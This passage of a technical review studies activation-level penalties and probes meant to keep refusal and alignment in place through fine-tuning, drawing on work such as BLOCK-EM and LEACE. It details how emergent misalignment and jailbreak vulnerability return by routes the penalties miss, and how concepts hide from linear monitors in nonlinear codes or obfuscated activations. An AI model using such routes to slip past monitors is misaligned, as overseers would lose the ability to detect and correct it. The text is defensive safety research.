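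### A refusal direction under weak and strong incentives

If this account is right, a fixed direction should hold better when the task gains little from moving the concept. Du and colleagues' experiments on refusal offer a partial test. Their penalty compares the model with its starting point along one refusal direction r at each layer:

α · Σ |r·h − r·h₀|

where h₀ is the hidden state before fine-tuning, α is the penalty strength, and the sum covers all layers and reply tokens. This is a true matching penalty, restricted to one direction per layer.

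If a unit of movement lowers the task loss by g, a squared penalty always permits some movement, whereas this absolute-value penalty holds the coordinate exactly in place while g is below α. Under the linear approximation, the absolute-value penalty fails completely once g exceeds α.

They fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, then tested the models with harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). The table gives the attacks' average success rate.

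| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Reasoning accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every penalised run shown here. Most whole-output penalties reduce accuracy much more than this, although using a strong penalty throughout training did reduce what the models learned.

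When Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction after training, it was closer to the original with the penalty than without it. In Waterbirds, a fixed penalty had the opposite effect. The results probably differ because the bird classifier gained from using the background, while reasoning problems offer little reward for moving information about harmful requests. The refusal direction probably drifted as a side effect of other changes, and a modest penalty could prevent much of that drift.

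Adding 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests created a direct incentive. With these examples included, the moderate penalty reduced attack success on LLaMA2 only from 67.1% to 56.0%. This fits the growth equation, but Du and colleagues measured the direction's drift only with harmless data. The weaker protection could also come from a penalty too small to hold r, without any re-encoding.

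The early strong penalty worked better than the constant one because the refusal direction drifted most in the first epoch, when the task loss was highest. But it requires a longer run, since the model learns little of the task while the penalty is strong.

### Removing or opposing a persona direction

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether blocking the training signal along a trait's persona vector stops a model from acquiring that trait. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on malicious replies while altering the gradient along the "evil" persona vector at every layer and token. A language model then scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

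| Gradient along the persona vector | Evil score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to point away from the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to point towards the trait | 96.1 |

Removing the component from the gradient made almost no difference. Hidden states change only through the weights, so weight updates from the rest of the gradient can still shift the states along the persona vector. The model may also have learned to express the trait through other directions. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Making the same changes along a random direction had little effect, so the persona vector does matter.

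A matching penalty pulls the coordinate back once it has moved, which removing the gradient does not do. The result with an opposing gradient suggests that such a pull can work for a short run. But Grant and colleagues forced the gradient's sign regardless of where the state was. When they trained beyond one epoch, this drove the states far along the axis and the model's answers became incoherent. A matching penalty should avoid that particular failure, because its pull weakens as the coordinate returns to the reference value and reverses if the coordinate overshoots.

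Steering a model away from an unwanted trait during training can strengthen that trait. Nadaf discusses related work in which steering away from a misaligned persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while projecting the persona out lowered it. A plausible explanation is that training offset the steering by shifting the hidden states towards the persona, and that shift remained when the steering stopped. Persona-vector steering adds the persona vector instead, which produces a helpful shift away from the persona.

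The useful direction may also depend on how the model is trained. Nadaf cites evidence that LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A designer who finds a direction in a LoRA run should therefore test it again before using it to anchor a fully fine-tuned model.

### Holding many sparse autoencoder features

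A single direction captures too little to preserve everything a model learned from an earlier task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) hold many more directions in *SAE-FD*. They train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the 4,096-dimensional output of the last layer's MLP. After the language model learns each task, they store its MLP outputs on 200 examples. While it learns the next task, they pass the stored and current outputs through the frozen autoencoder and penalise the difference.

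The penalty has two terms. The first penalises squared differences in the latents that were active in the stored example, which leaves inactive latents free for new tasks. The second penalises any change in the angle of the whole latent vector. This vector includes the values of inactive latents before the autoencoder sets them to zero, so the second term partly constrains those latents too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes financial sentiment, code completion and German text simplification. The last column below is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, after the model had learned the later ones.

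| Model and training | Final average accuracy | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA without a penalty | 34.3% | −18.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SAE features, fixed λ = 1 | 51.4% | −2.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SAE features, adaptive λ | 52.7% | −0.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, raw MLP outputs | 51.3% | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, SAE features | 53.5% | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B, raw MLP outputs | 56.8% | −3.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SAE features | 57.1% | −1.5 |

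Anchoring clearly reduces forgetting. The advantage of SAE features over raw vectors is smaller and less consistent. SAE features improve accuracy by two points on Vicuna but hardly at all on Mistral, where they mostly reduce forgetting. The benchmark also used only one task order, so the smaller differences are hard to trust.

Adjusting λ during training had a large effect on forgetting. The rule aims to keep the penalty at a fixed share ρ of the total loss:

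λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) × task loss/feature distance

With the default ρ = 0.15, λ is high at the start of a task and falls as the model learns, which resembles Du and colleagues' strong early penalty. But the rule also lowers λ when the features drift further. If the squared distance quadruples and the task loss stays the same, λ falls to a quarter, and the pull back towards the stored features halves. This may be a reasonable compromise for preserving task skills. For a safety anchor, it weakens the constraint just as the hidden states move away from the reference, so the designer should at least set a firm lower limit on λ.

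The wide set of latents still leaves gaps. The loss covers only one MLP's output, so the rest of the residual stream can change in ways that leave that output the same. The autoencoder also stays fixed while the model trains. It explained more than 99% of the variance at first and more than 90% throughout the eight tasks, so a growing part of the signal may lie outside what it describes.

### Suppressing a concept and preserving one

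A matching penalty sends no gradient to the layers above the anchor, whereas the Waterbirds penalty, on (∇s·v)², constrains how the readout responds to the state. If the readout is built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, the Waterbirds penalty sends no gradient to the encoder. An anchor could also penalise changes in the upper layers' sensitivity to v, relative to the reference. This would limit one kind of change above the anchored layer, but none of these experiments tested it.

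The growth equation also applies to anchors when the new task rewards a change in behaviour that the held direction used to control. The task error then favours making that change through any free direction that the upper layers can read. Holding more of those directions reduces ‖Pw‖² and slows re-encoding, but it also slows legitimate learning, which uses the same directions. Matching the full state tightly brings ‖Pw‖² close to zero at that layer, so no direction there needs to be followed.

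Refreshing needs more care in an anchor than in Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues wanted the penalty to follow the background wherever it went, so they could abandon the old direction. If an anchor's designer replaces the refusal direction v₀ with a newly computed vₜ, the model's state along v₀ is no longer protected, even though the upper layers may still depend on it. It would be safer to keep v₀ and add vₜ, with the penalty

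(v₀·δ)² + (vₜ·δ)²

where δ is again the difference from the reference's hidden state. (If the two directions overlap, the designer should penalise the plane they span, so as not to count the shared part twice.) The reference carries little of the concept along the part of vₜ that is new, so the added term pulls the new copy back out.

The designer can compute vₜ from the same paired prompts every few dozen steps and log its angle to v₀. A large angle early in training means the concept's encoding is changing faster than the anchor can follow, so the designer needs a shorter interval or a wider set of held directions. A small angle is weaker evidence that the anchor has held, because a difference of means reflects only changes in the average state.

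## Behaviour carried by distributed or nonlinear codes

A difference of means can't detect a concept that leaves the average hidden state unchanged. Such a concept can still control the model's behaviour, because later layers can respond to combinations of coordinates that no single direction captures.

### A concept with no direction

Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state, a and b, each take the value +1 or −1. They are always equal for harmful requests and always different for harmless ones.

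| Request | Values of (a, b), equally common | Average | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

A linear reader computes a score w₁a + w₂b, which averages zero in both classes whatever the weights. If we train it with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, the best it can do is give every request the same probability of being harmful. One nonlinear layer is enough to recover the class. Two ReLU units compute

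ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) = |a + b|

which is 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they differ.

A linear probe can find a signal that is spread thinly over many coordinates, but the product example has no direction for the probe to find. If a concept shifts each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.01, no single coordinate changes much, but together the changes make a shift of length 0.64 in one direction.

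*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule that a linear reader can do no better than a constant prediction, whatever the convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average state. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear reader does no better on the individual states than it would if each were replaced by its class average, and equal averages carry no information about the class. The paper's method, also called LEACE, edits the states to make the averages equal while moving them as little as possible in mean squared distance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a four-point example, much like the one above, in which a curved boundary still separates the classes after LEACE.

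Language models rely on the linear information that LEACE removes. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. But they didn't train the model further, so it couldn't learn to use any nonlinear information that remained. They left open whether gradient descent would get around such a constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

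### LEACE inside a trainable image model

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 while training the whole network on Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label perfectly. They then tested how well various probes could distinguish land backgrounds from water backgrounds.

Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen water image higher than a randomly chosen land image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the reader tends to score land images higher.

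| Reader at layer 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear direction | 0.44 |
| Newly fitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probes, original and newly fitted | Above 0.98 |

Both linear readers recovered within two layers. A designer who tested only layer 9 with linear probes would have concluded that the background was nearly gone, even though the next layers could still make it available.

The AUROC of 0.59 is consistent with the theorem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC measures ranking, so two classes with equal average scores can have an AUROC other than 0.5. Suppose every land image scores 0, while a quarter of the water images score −3 and the rest score +1. Both averages are zero, but the AUROC is 0.75.

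The background remained readable because LEACE equalises the class averages but not other statistics. At layer 9, the two classes formed clouds of points with the same centre but different orientations. Similarly, in the small example, a and b rise together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other. Even a nonlinear probe using only the two directions of greatest variation reached 0.842.

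Fel and colleagues say that the background moved from the averages into the covariances. The measurement alone doesn't show that training moved it there, since the differences in covariance may have existed before LEACE removed the linear part. The original nonlinear probe scored well, which suggests that much of the information was already there.

There are also two possible explanations for why an erased concept becomes linearly readable again. The next layers may have decoded it from the covariance differences, as Fel and colleagues propose. But if the eraser covers only some tokens, attention can also bring the concept back from the others, a possibility they acknowledge for sequence models.

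### How a ReLU layer makes a product code

Fel and colleagues explain the nonlinear code with a small calculation. Suppose one ReLU unit receives a + b, where b is an unwanted feature and a is another feature the model needs. If a = 3, the unit passes a small change in b through unchanged. If a = −3, it outputs zero and blocks the change. Averaged over positive and negative values of a, about half of b gets through.

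A projection can remove that average, but a remainder of about +½b is left when a is positive and −½b when a is negative. In exact terms, the part of the unit's output that changes sign with b is

½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] = ½[b + ab/max(|a|, |b|)]

The first term on the right is the linear code. The second has the sign of the product ab, and if a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, it is uncorrelated with b, so a linear eraser does not remove it. A later nonlinear layer that also receives a can undo the sign of a and recover b.

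Any ReLU layer that mixes the two features contains some of this nonlinear code, even with random weights. Fel and colleagues checked this in their small residual network, which has one ReLU block below the projection and one above. A nonlinear probe explained 94% to 95% of the variance in the unwanted feature before training, with the linear code erased. During training, the code grew stronger and the upper block learned to use it.

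When the projection was refitted every ten steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of that variance and a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The nonlinear part grew from 4% to about 29% of the typical size of the projected state. Task accuracy just after a fresh projection was 80%, close to the 80.6% possible with full use of the feature, so by then linear erasure had almost no effect on the network's performance.

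This change is slower than linear re-encoding, because a product code helps only if the upper layers can decode it, and training does little to teach them this while the code is weak. In a version of the experiment with five random seeds and a refit every 20 steps, the network at first kept rebuilding a linear code, but by step 600 to 800 it had switched to relying on the nonlinear one in every run. A refit schedule that works early in a run may therefore stop working later. In the other version, which had one seed, the network still had a linear code after 6,000 steps with the same refit interval, so no fixed interval separates runs that keep a linear code from runs that switch to a nonlinear one.

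The code also needs a nonlinear decoder. When Fel and colleagues removed the upper ReLU block, a nonlinear probe could still recover the feature from the layer below the linear output, explaining 93% of its variance, but the network's accuracy fell to chance because the linear output could not use that information.

Waterbirds provides weaker support for the exact formula. The layer 9 result shows that information remained in the covariances, but Fel and colleagues don't claim that this information had the same form as in the small network.

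### Moved, erased or nonlinear

When the original probe stops working, the concept may have moved to another linear direction, disappeared from the layer, or remained only in nonlinear form. Testing new probes at the same layer helps distinguish these cases.

| Outcome | Original linear probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Fails | Works | Works |
| Erased | Fails | Fails | Fails |
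| Nonlinear | Fails | Fails | Works |

Fel and colleagues trained language models to give fewer harmful answers and found a clear case of the harmfulness representation moving. In runs where the training gradient passed through a harmfulness probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, but a new linear probe on the same layer scored 0.84 to 0.86.

Their example of erasure is the refreshed Gradient × Input penalty on Waterbirds, which merged the states for land and water backgrounds. In the DINOv2 run in which they tracked several probes, the original direction fell to near chance, but newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. Most of the separation was gone, but what remained was still linear, so "erased" is a little too strong, at least for that run. With another image network, ResNet-50, the same penalty left the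 background linearly readable throughout.

There is little evidence for nonlinear codes outside the small network. In the harmfulness experiments, a nonlinear probe beat a newly fitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same margin as in a control run with no penalty on harmfulness. This held even when training refitted its probe after every update. These results, the closest to a safety anchor on a language model, show little sign of a product code.

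Fel and colleagues also report no such code when LEACE acts at DINOv2's last layer, because the nonlinear probe there beat the linear one by at most 0.004. That small gap is limited evidence because they measured it before erasure, when the linear probe already scored above 0.96 and a nonlinear probe had almost no room to do better.

### Why the test needs a fresh reader

A related problem arose in fairness research. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify tweets without encoding the writer's race, gender or age. They trained a second classifier to predict the attribute from the network's hidden state, and trained the network to make that classifier fail.

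During training, this second classifier's accuracy stayed near chance, at about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It recovered the attribute 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 59% to 72% without adversarial training. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information, although the second classifier's accuracy had suggested that it removed all of it.

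The two classifiers had the same capacity, so the network could have produced these results without adopting a more complex code. The training classifier may have failed to keep up as the network changed. Its score still couldn't serve as the final test, and using larger classifiers or several at once didn't fully solve the problem.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues arrange possible readers in five levels, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before. The levels work well as a sequence of tests in an audit.

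| Level | Reader | What failure shows | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | That probe no longer works | A new linear probe may work |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Little linear information is available there | The concept may be in a nonlinear code |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | This kind of probe can't find it with these data | The code may be more complex, or involve other tokens |
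| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept isn't readable there by this method | Other layers or tokens may carry it |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | That model doesn't detect the concept in the text | The trained model may still represent it internally |

After a failure at level 1, a new probe is needed before drawing any conclusion about the concept. The angle between the old and new difference-of-means directions can't replace this test, because a probe can still work after the direction rotates if the classes remain separated along the direction the probe uses. In one harmfulness run on Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means direction rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still scored 0.84.

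Level 2 needs enough labelled examples and a comparison with the frozen reference. If a new probe also fails on the reference, the concept may never have been linearly readable at that layer.

A nonlinear probe at level 3 raises the opposite problem. Hidden states almost always identify the prompt, so a powerful enough probe can compute the concept even if the model never does. The designer can limit this by giving the probe about as much capacity as the next few layers, and by training the same kind of probe on the reference. If the probe succeeds on both models, it may only show that the concept can be extracted from the text.

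Failure at level 3 can be misleading too. Suppose the class depends on the product of three ±1 coordinates, and all eight combinations are equally common. Each coordinate then averages zero in both classes, and every pair is uncorrelated in both, so a reader that uses only averages and covariances can't tell the classes apart. One token could also carry a and another token b, as in the first example. No probe on either token alone could recover their product, but attention could combine them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss higher-order codes and codes spread across tokens or layers.

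Level 4 is useful when a probe fails at the anchored layer but the behaviour persists. If a linear probe works two layers higher, the model has made the information accessible again, though the information may have come from other tokens. Level 5 can detect harmful answers without finding any internal code, so the auditor cannot infer from a detection whether the anchor held.

None of these tests shows that a readable concept controls behaviour. Some of the Waterbirds penalties sharply reduced the classifier's reliance on the background but left the original background probe close to perfect. Conversely, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that detectors can classify hidden states as ordinary while harmful behaviour persists. So behavioural tests have to run alongside all five levels.

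### Does whole-state matching close this gap?

LEACE constrains only the averages of groups of states, while a whole-state matching penalty constrains the state at each matched token. If the match is exact, all averages, covariances and products on the matched tokens are the same as in the reference, and training can't add a new nonlinear code on those tokens without changing a state.

An approximate match also limits how much these statistics can change. If the root-mean-square distance between new and reference states over the matched tokens is ε, the average and standard deviation in any direction can each change by at most ε. For a class that makes up a fraction p of the tokens, the limit is ε/√p. The statistics of a class with 1% of the tokens could therefore change by up to 10ε, which is a good reason to log distances separately for rare but important inputs, such as harmful requests.

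This penalty is also no smaller for a product code than for a linear one. Suppose training adds a new signal z, equal to ±1, by moving each state 0.5 along a unit vector v. The movement could be linear, 0.5zv, or a product, 0.5zsv, where s is the sign of an independent feature that is equally often positive and negative. The squared movement is 0.25 per token in both cases. But the linear version shifts the average states for z = 1 and z = −1 by 0.5 in opposite directions, while the product version leaves both averages unchanged. Detecting the product version therefore requires logging the distance for each token, not just the class averages.

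A whole-state penalty penalises a product code as much as a linear one, and the product code is harder to decode. Training would probably favour the linear code, so the small network's results are a poor guide to this kind of anchor. They are more relevant to anchors that cover a few directions and find new ones from differences of means. Such an anchor would resist a product code written along a direction it already covers, because it squares each token's movement, but it wouldn't detect one written elsewhere. The designer could also compute the main directions of the movement δ, which can reveal large changes that average to zero.

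Blocking nonlinear information directly is difficult. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brought nonlinear probes close to chance, but the information became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that all its methods for removing quadratic information backfired in training, and recommends caution with them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can reliably prevent all nonlinear recovery of the information without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Matching the whole hidden state to the frozen reference does not require listing the possible codes.

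However, the layers above the anchor can still use nonlinear information that the reference's states already contain, as the untrained ReLU network's states did. Those layers may therefore be able to respond to a concept even if a linear probe finds no trace of it at the anchored layer.

The penalty may also give little weight to changes in a nonlinear feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute one linear and one nonlinear feature of the same input. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. If their contributions are additive, deleting the nonlinear feature would increase the squared distance by about a tenth as much as deleting the linear one, although the network would lose an equally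 important function.

Similarity comparisons had the same weakness. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the simple feature and very different from one trained only on the complex feature. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. An aligned model's rule for when to refuse may well be complex in this sense, though nobody has measured how much of the variance in its hidden states the rule explains. If the share is small, D could stay low and similarity high even after training has removed the rule.

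## Finding the route when unwanted behaviour returns

When unwanted behaviour returns although the penalty is low, training has used something the penalty doesn't cover. A larger λ may not help, so the designer has to find out what to cover instead. The most thorough published example of this is Ustaomeroglu and Qu's work on BLOCK-EM, a penalty on sparse autoencoder latents that they presented at ICML in 2026. The penalty prevented most emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but much of it returned during a second pass, and they ran a series of tests to trace how.

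### How BLOCK-EM chooses what to penalise

BLOCK-EM needs a model that has already gone wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu made one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice with no penalty. They compared it with the original at the output of layer 20 (of 32), where a public sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state as about 131,000 latents. Three steps reduced these to 20:

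1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. They kept the 250 latents whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of the 500, adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the hidden state of every token. They ranked the latents by how much misalignment this added to the original model when they pushed one way, and how much it removed from the misaligned model when they pushed the other way. Up to 80 latents remained.
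3. They tried a range of steering strengths for each remaining latent, up to the point where 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the 20 with the strongest effects.

They then fine-tuned the original model again, this time with a penalty. Write zₖ for the activation of latent k in the trained model and zₖ⁰ for its activation in the frozen reference at the same token. K⁺ contains the chosen latents that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ those that fell. The penalty at one token is

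Σ over K⁺ of max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

and training averages it over the tokens of the reply. Movement the other way is free.

The steering tests were important. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had shifted most, without steering tests, worked only partly. Randomly swapping latents between K⁺ and K⁻ also made the penalty much less effective, so the direction in which a latent moves matters as well as the choice of latent.

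### One epoch of training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained with LoRA for one pass through the data and asked each model 29 new questions. Without the penalty, 40% of the answers were misaligned. At λ = 1,000, misalignment fell to 21%, with hardly any extra incoherence and about as much bad financial advice as without the penalty. At λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

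Blocking the same 20 latents, which were found with financial advice, also reduced misalignment in six other domains, including health advice and code with security holes. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% of its original value. At similar performance on the narrow task, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty or persona-vector steering did.

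*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) helps explain how 20 latents out of 131,000 can have such a large effect. It finds that only 7% to 27% of latents shift at all during fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of them account for most of the total shift. But in a dictionary of 131,000, 7% would be about 9,000 latents, which leaves training plenty of alternatives to any 20.

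The number of penalised latents also matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased it from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. They suspected that the three latents added just before the drop were especially important, but penalising only those three had a weak effect. The behaviour seems to depend on many latents, so that when only a few are penalised, training can still produce it through the others.

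A fixed set of latents may also fail to transfer to very different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracts a misalignment direction from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on insecure code, then removes that direction from the same model trained instead on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A designer who reuses latents from one dataset on another should therefore repeat the steering tests on the new dataset.

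### The second epoch

For runs longer than one epoch, Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed the learning-rate schedule. The one-epoch runs lowered the rate steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, while the longer runs held it at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, the same average. Two epochs are therefore about twice as much training as one, but still only about 185 updates of 64 examples each.

By then, 32% of the answers were misaligned at λ = 3,000. Misalignment also gradually returned at other penalty strengths, including high ones, while the penalty itself stayed near zero throughout the run.

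"Near zero" could hide a lot if λ were small, but a rough calculation suggests that it didn't here. In the selection stage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave extra attention to latents whose average activation had shifted by at least 0.042. If one penalised latent moved that far in the bad direction on every reply token, it would add

3,000 × 0.042² ≈ 5.3

to the loss, more than the whole task loss in most fine-tuning runs. The penalty was strong enough to hold the 20 latents on the training text, and the behaviour came back anyway.

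They considered three explanations:

- Fine-tuning had changed what the latents represent, so that holding them no longer held the behaviour.
- Other directions at layer 20 had taken over.
- The layers above 20, which get no gradient from the penalty, had learned to produce misaligned answers from states that satisfied it.

Another possibility, which they did not list, is that the 20 latents stayed in place on the financial training data but moved on the general questions. The logged penalty would still have been near zero, because they measured it on the replies in the training data and measured misalignment on the general questions.

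### Whether the latents kept their meaning

The sparse autoencoder is trained only on the original model, so the penalty relies on its latents keeping the same meaning as the model changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked this by tracking how well the autoencoder reconstructed the layer-20 states during the longer run, and found that reconstruction stayed good. They also cited earlier evidence that autoencoders remain usable after fine-tuning, and concluded that a change in the latents' meaning was less likely to be the main cause.

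The test rules out a large mismatch between the dictionary and the fine-tuned model, but it is much weaker evidence about individual latents. The same is true of some of the earlier work they relied on. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders trained on pretrained models to the chat versions. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's real states with the reconstructed ones harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat weights differ unusually far from the base model's. Kissane and colleagues measured only how well the autoencoder worked as a whole, and left it to later work to find which latents had changed.

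*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their chat versions. Autoencoders trained on the pretrained models still reconstructed the chat models' states fairly well. But at tokens where the two versions' states differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either version were active in both. These tokens were deliberately unrepresentative, but they show that reconstruction can stay good even when different latents are active.

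Their refusal example is the most relevant to an anchor. They listed the 64 latents in Gemma-2-2B that responded most strongly to harmful requests, making one list for the chat model and one for the pretrained model. The lists shared five latents. When they combined the latents on the chat model's list into one direction and removed it, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from nearly all to about 10%. Chat training had apparently put existing latents to a new use.

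Turning a pretrained model into a chat model takes far more training than BLOCK-EM's 185 LoRA updates, so those updates probably caused less drift. But latents can change quickly. In Chopra's logical-inference run, the cosine similarity between the old and new latents at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after the first 400 of 2,000 training examples.

These results also make the first two explanations harder to tell apart. The penalty detects when a penalised latent starts to fire in a new context, but not when an unpenalised latent takes over its role, whether one describes this as a change in the unpenalised latent's meaning or as a gap in coverage. A more direct test would steer the two-epoch model with the original 20 latents. If pushing them back still reduced misalignment, they would still be at least partly responsible for the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the old steering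 scores for these latents, so they did not make this comparison.

Stable reconstruction can also mean that the autoencoder misses the same large part of the state throughout. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used here, explained only about 57% of the variance on the paper's data. They trained a new one that explained about 90%. A penalty on an autoencoder's latents cannot constrain what the autoencoder leaves out, however many latents the designer selects. Fine-tuning does leave traces in that missing part. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* trains detectors to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data, and they recover much of the signal from the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Whether misalignment can use the same space is an open question.

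A latent can also carry a signal below its activation threshold, where its input can rise considerably without changing the penalty. Ning and colleagues therefore penalise the value before the threshold is applied. They also set a limit for each latent, because a few latents can drift far while the average stays within its limit.

### Freezing the later layers

To test whether the later layers were responsible, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned.

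They applied LoRA only to the attention and MLP matrices, so in that run the output matrix was fixed as well, and everything above layer 20 was the same as in the original model. The outputs could change only if the states at layer 20 changed, so the misalignment must have passed through layer 20 in some form that the penalty allowed.

The later layers may still have mattered when they were free to train. In the one-epoch setting, freezing them clearly helped when combined with the penalty. With the layers frozen and no penalty, misalignment was 38%, close to the 40% from ordinary training, so freezing did little by itself. As λ rose, misalignment fell to 3%, while incoherence stayed near its starting level even at λ = 50,000, and the model learned the narrow task just as well. Perhaps the free layers had been learning to work around the penalty, or perhaps they had been adapting to unusual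 states from the layers below in a way that made the answers incoherent. Either way, a designer who can freeze the layers above the anchor has good reason to do so, but should not expect this to stop misalignment from returning.

Another way to deal with later layers is to apply the penalty at the last layer, so that none come after it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried this by repeating the whole selection procedure at layer 32, which let the penalty's gradient reach every layer. The penalty suppressed misalignment much less there than at layer 20. The comparison is not quite fair, because the only autoencoder they had for layer 32 came from the pretrained version of Llama rather than the chat version.

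There is independent reason to think this kind of penalty would work better at middle layers, though. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* sorts the latents that shift most by what they respond to. At middle layers, it finds clear groups for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, which grow stronger, and for refusal and empathy, which grow weaker. In later layers, most of these latents concern the structure of the output. By the last layer, a general disposition may have turned into many separate preferences for particular words, and 20 latents would cover only a few of them.

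### Patching the model that failed

The freezing experiments show what can happen when layers are frozen, but the original failure occurred with all layers free, and training might have taken a different route there. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore also used activation patching to examine the model from that run, which gave misaligned answers 32% of the time.

They first replaced the hidden states of all prompt tokens with the original model's, one layer at a time, and let the failed model write its answer without further changes. Replacing them in lower layers reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or above. They treat this as weak evidence that the lower layers set up the behaviour, which seems right. Sharma and Trivedi saw a similar pattern in models trained without any penalty, so the result does little to show how training gets around one.

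The second experiment is more informative. At each step of the answer, it ran the original model on the text so far and copied the original's layer-20 state for the newest token into the failed model. The prompt's states and all the weights did not change. Misalignment fell from 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

The later layers of the failed model therefore could not produce misaligned answers when the reply tokens had their original layer-20 states, even though the prompt tokens kept their states from the failed model. The signal had to pass through the reply tokens at layer 20, which the penalty covers, so the unpenalised prompt tokens are unlikely to be the final route. Training may well have used the prompt tokens to build the signal in the lower layers, but attention then had to carry it to the reply tokens by layer 20.

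The remaining candidate is some part of the layer-20 reply state that the penalty missed. That could be other latents, the part of the state outside the dictionary, or the original 20 latents behaving differently on general questions. Patching the whole state replaces all of these at once, so it can't separate them.

### Looking for the new carriers

To see whether the misalignment had returned through other latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the three selection steps, comparing the failed model with the original, and got another 20 latents at layer 20. A latent's steering score is the misalignment it can add to the original model plus the misalignment it can remove from the misaligned one, in percentage points. The new latents averaged 14, compared with 24 for the original latents.

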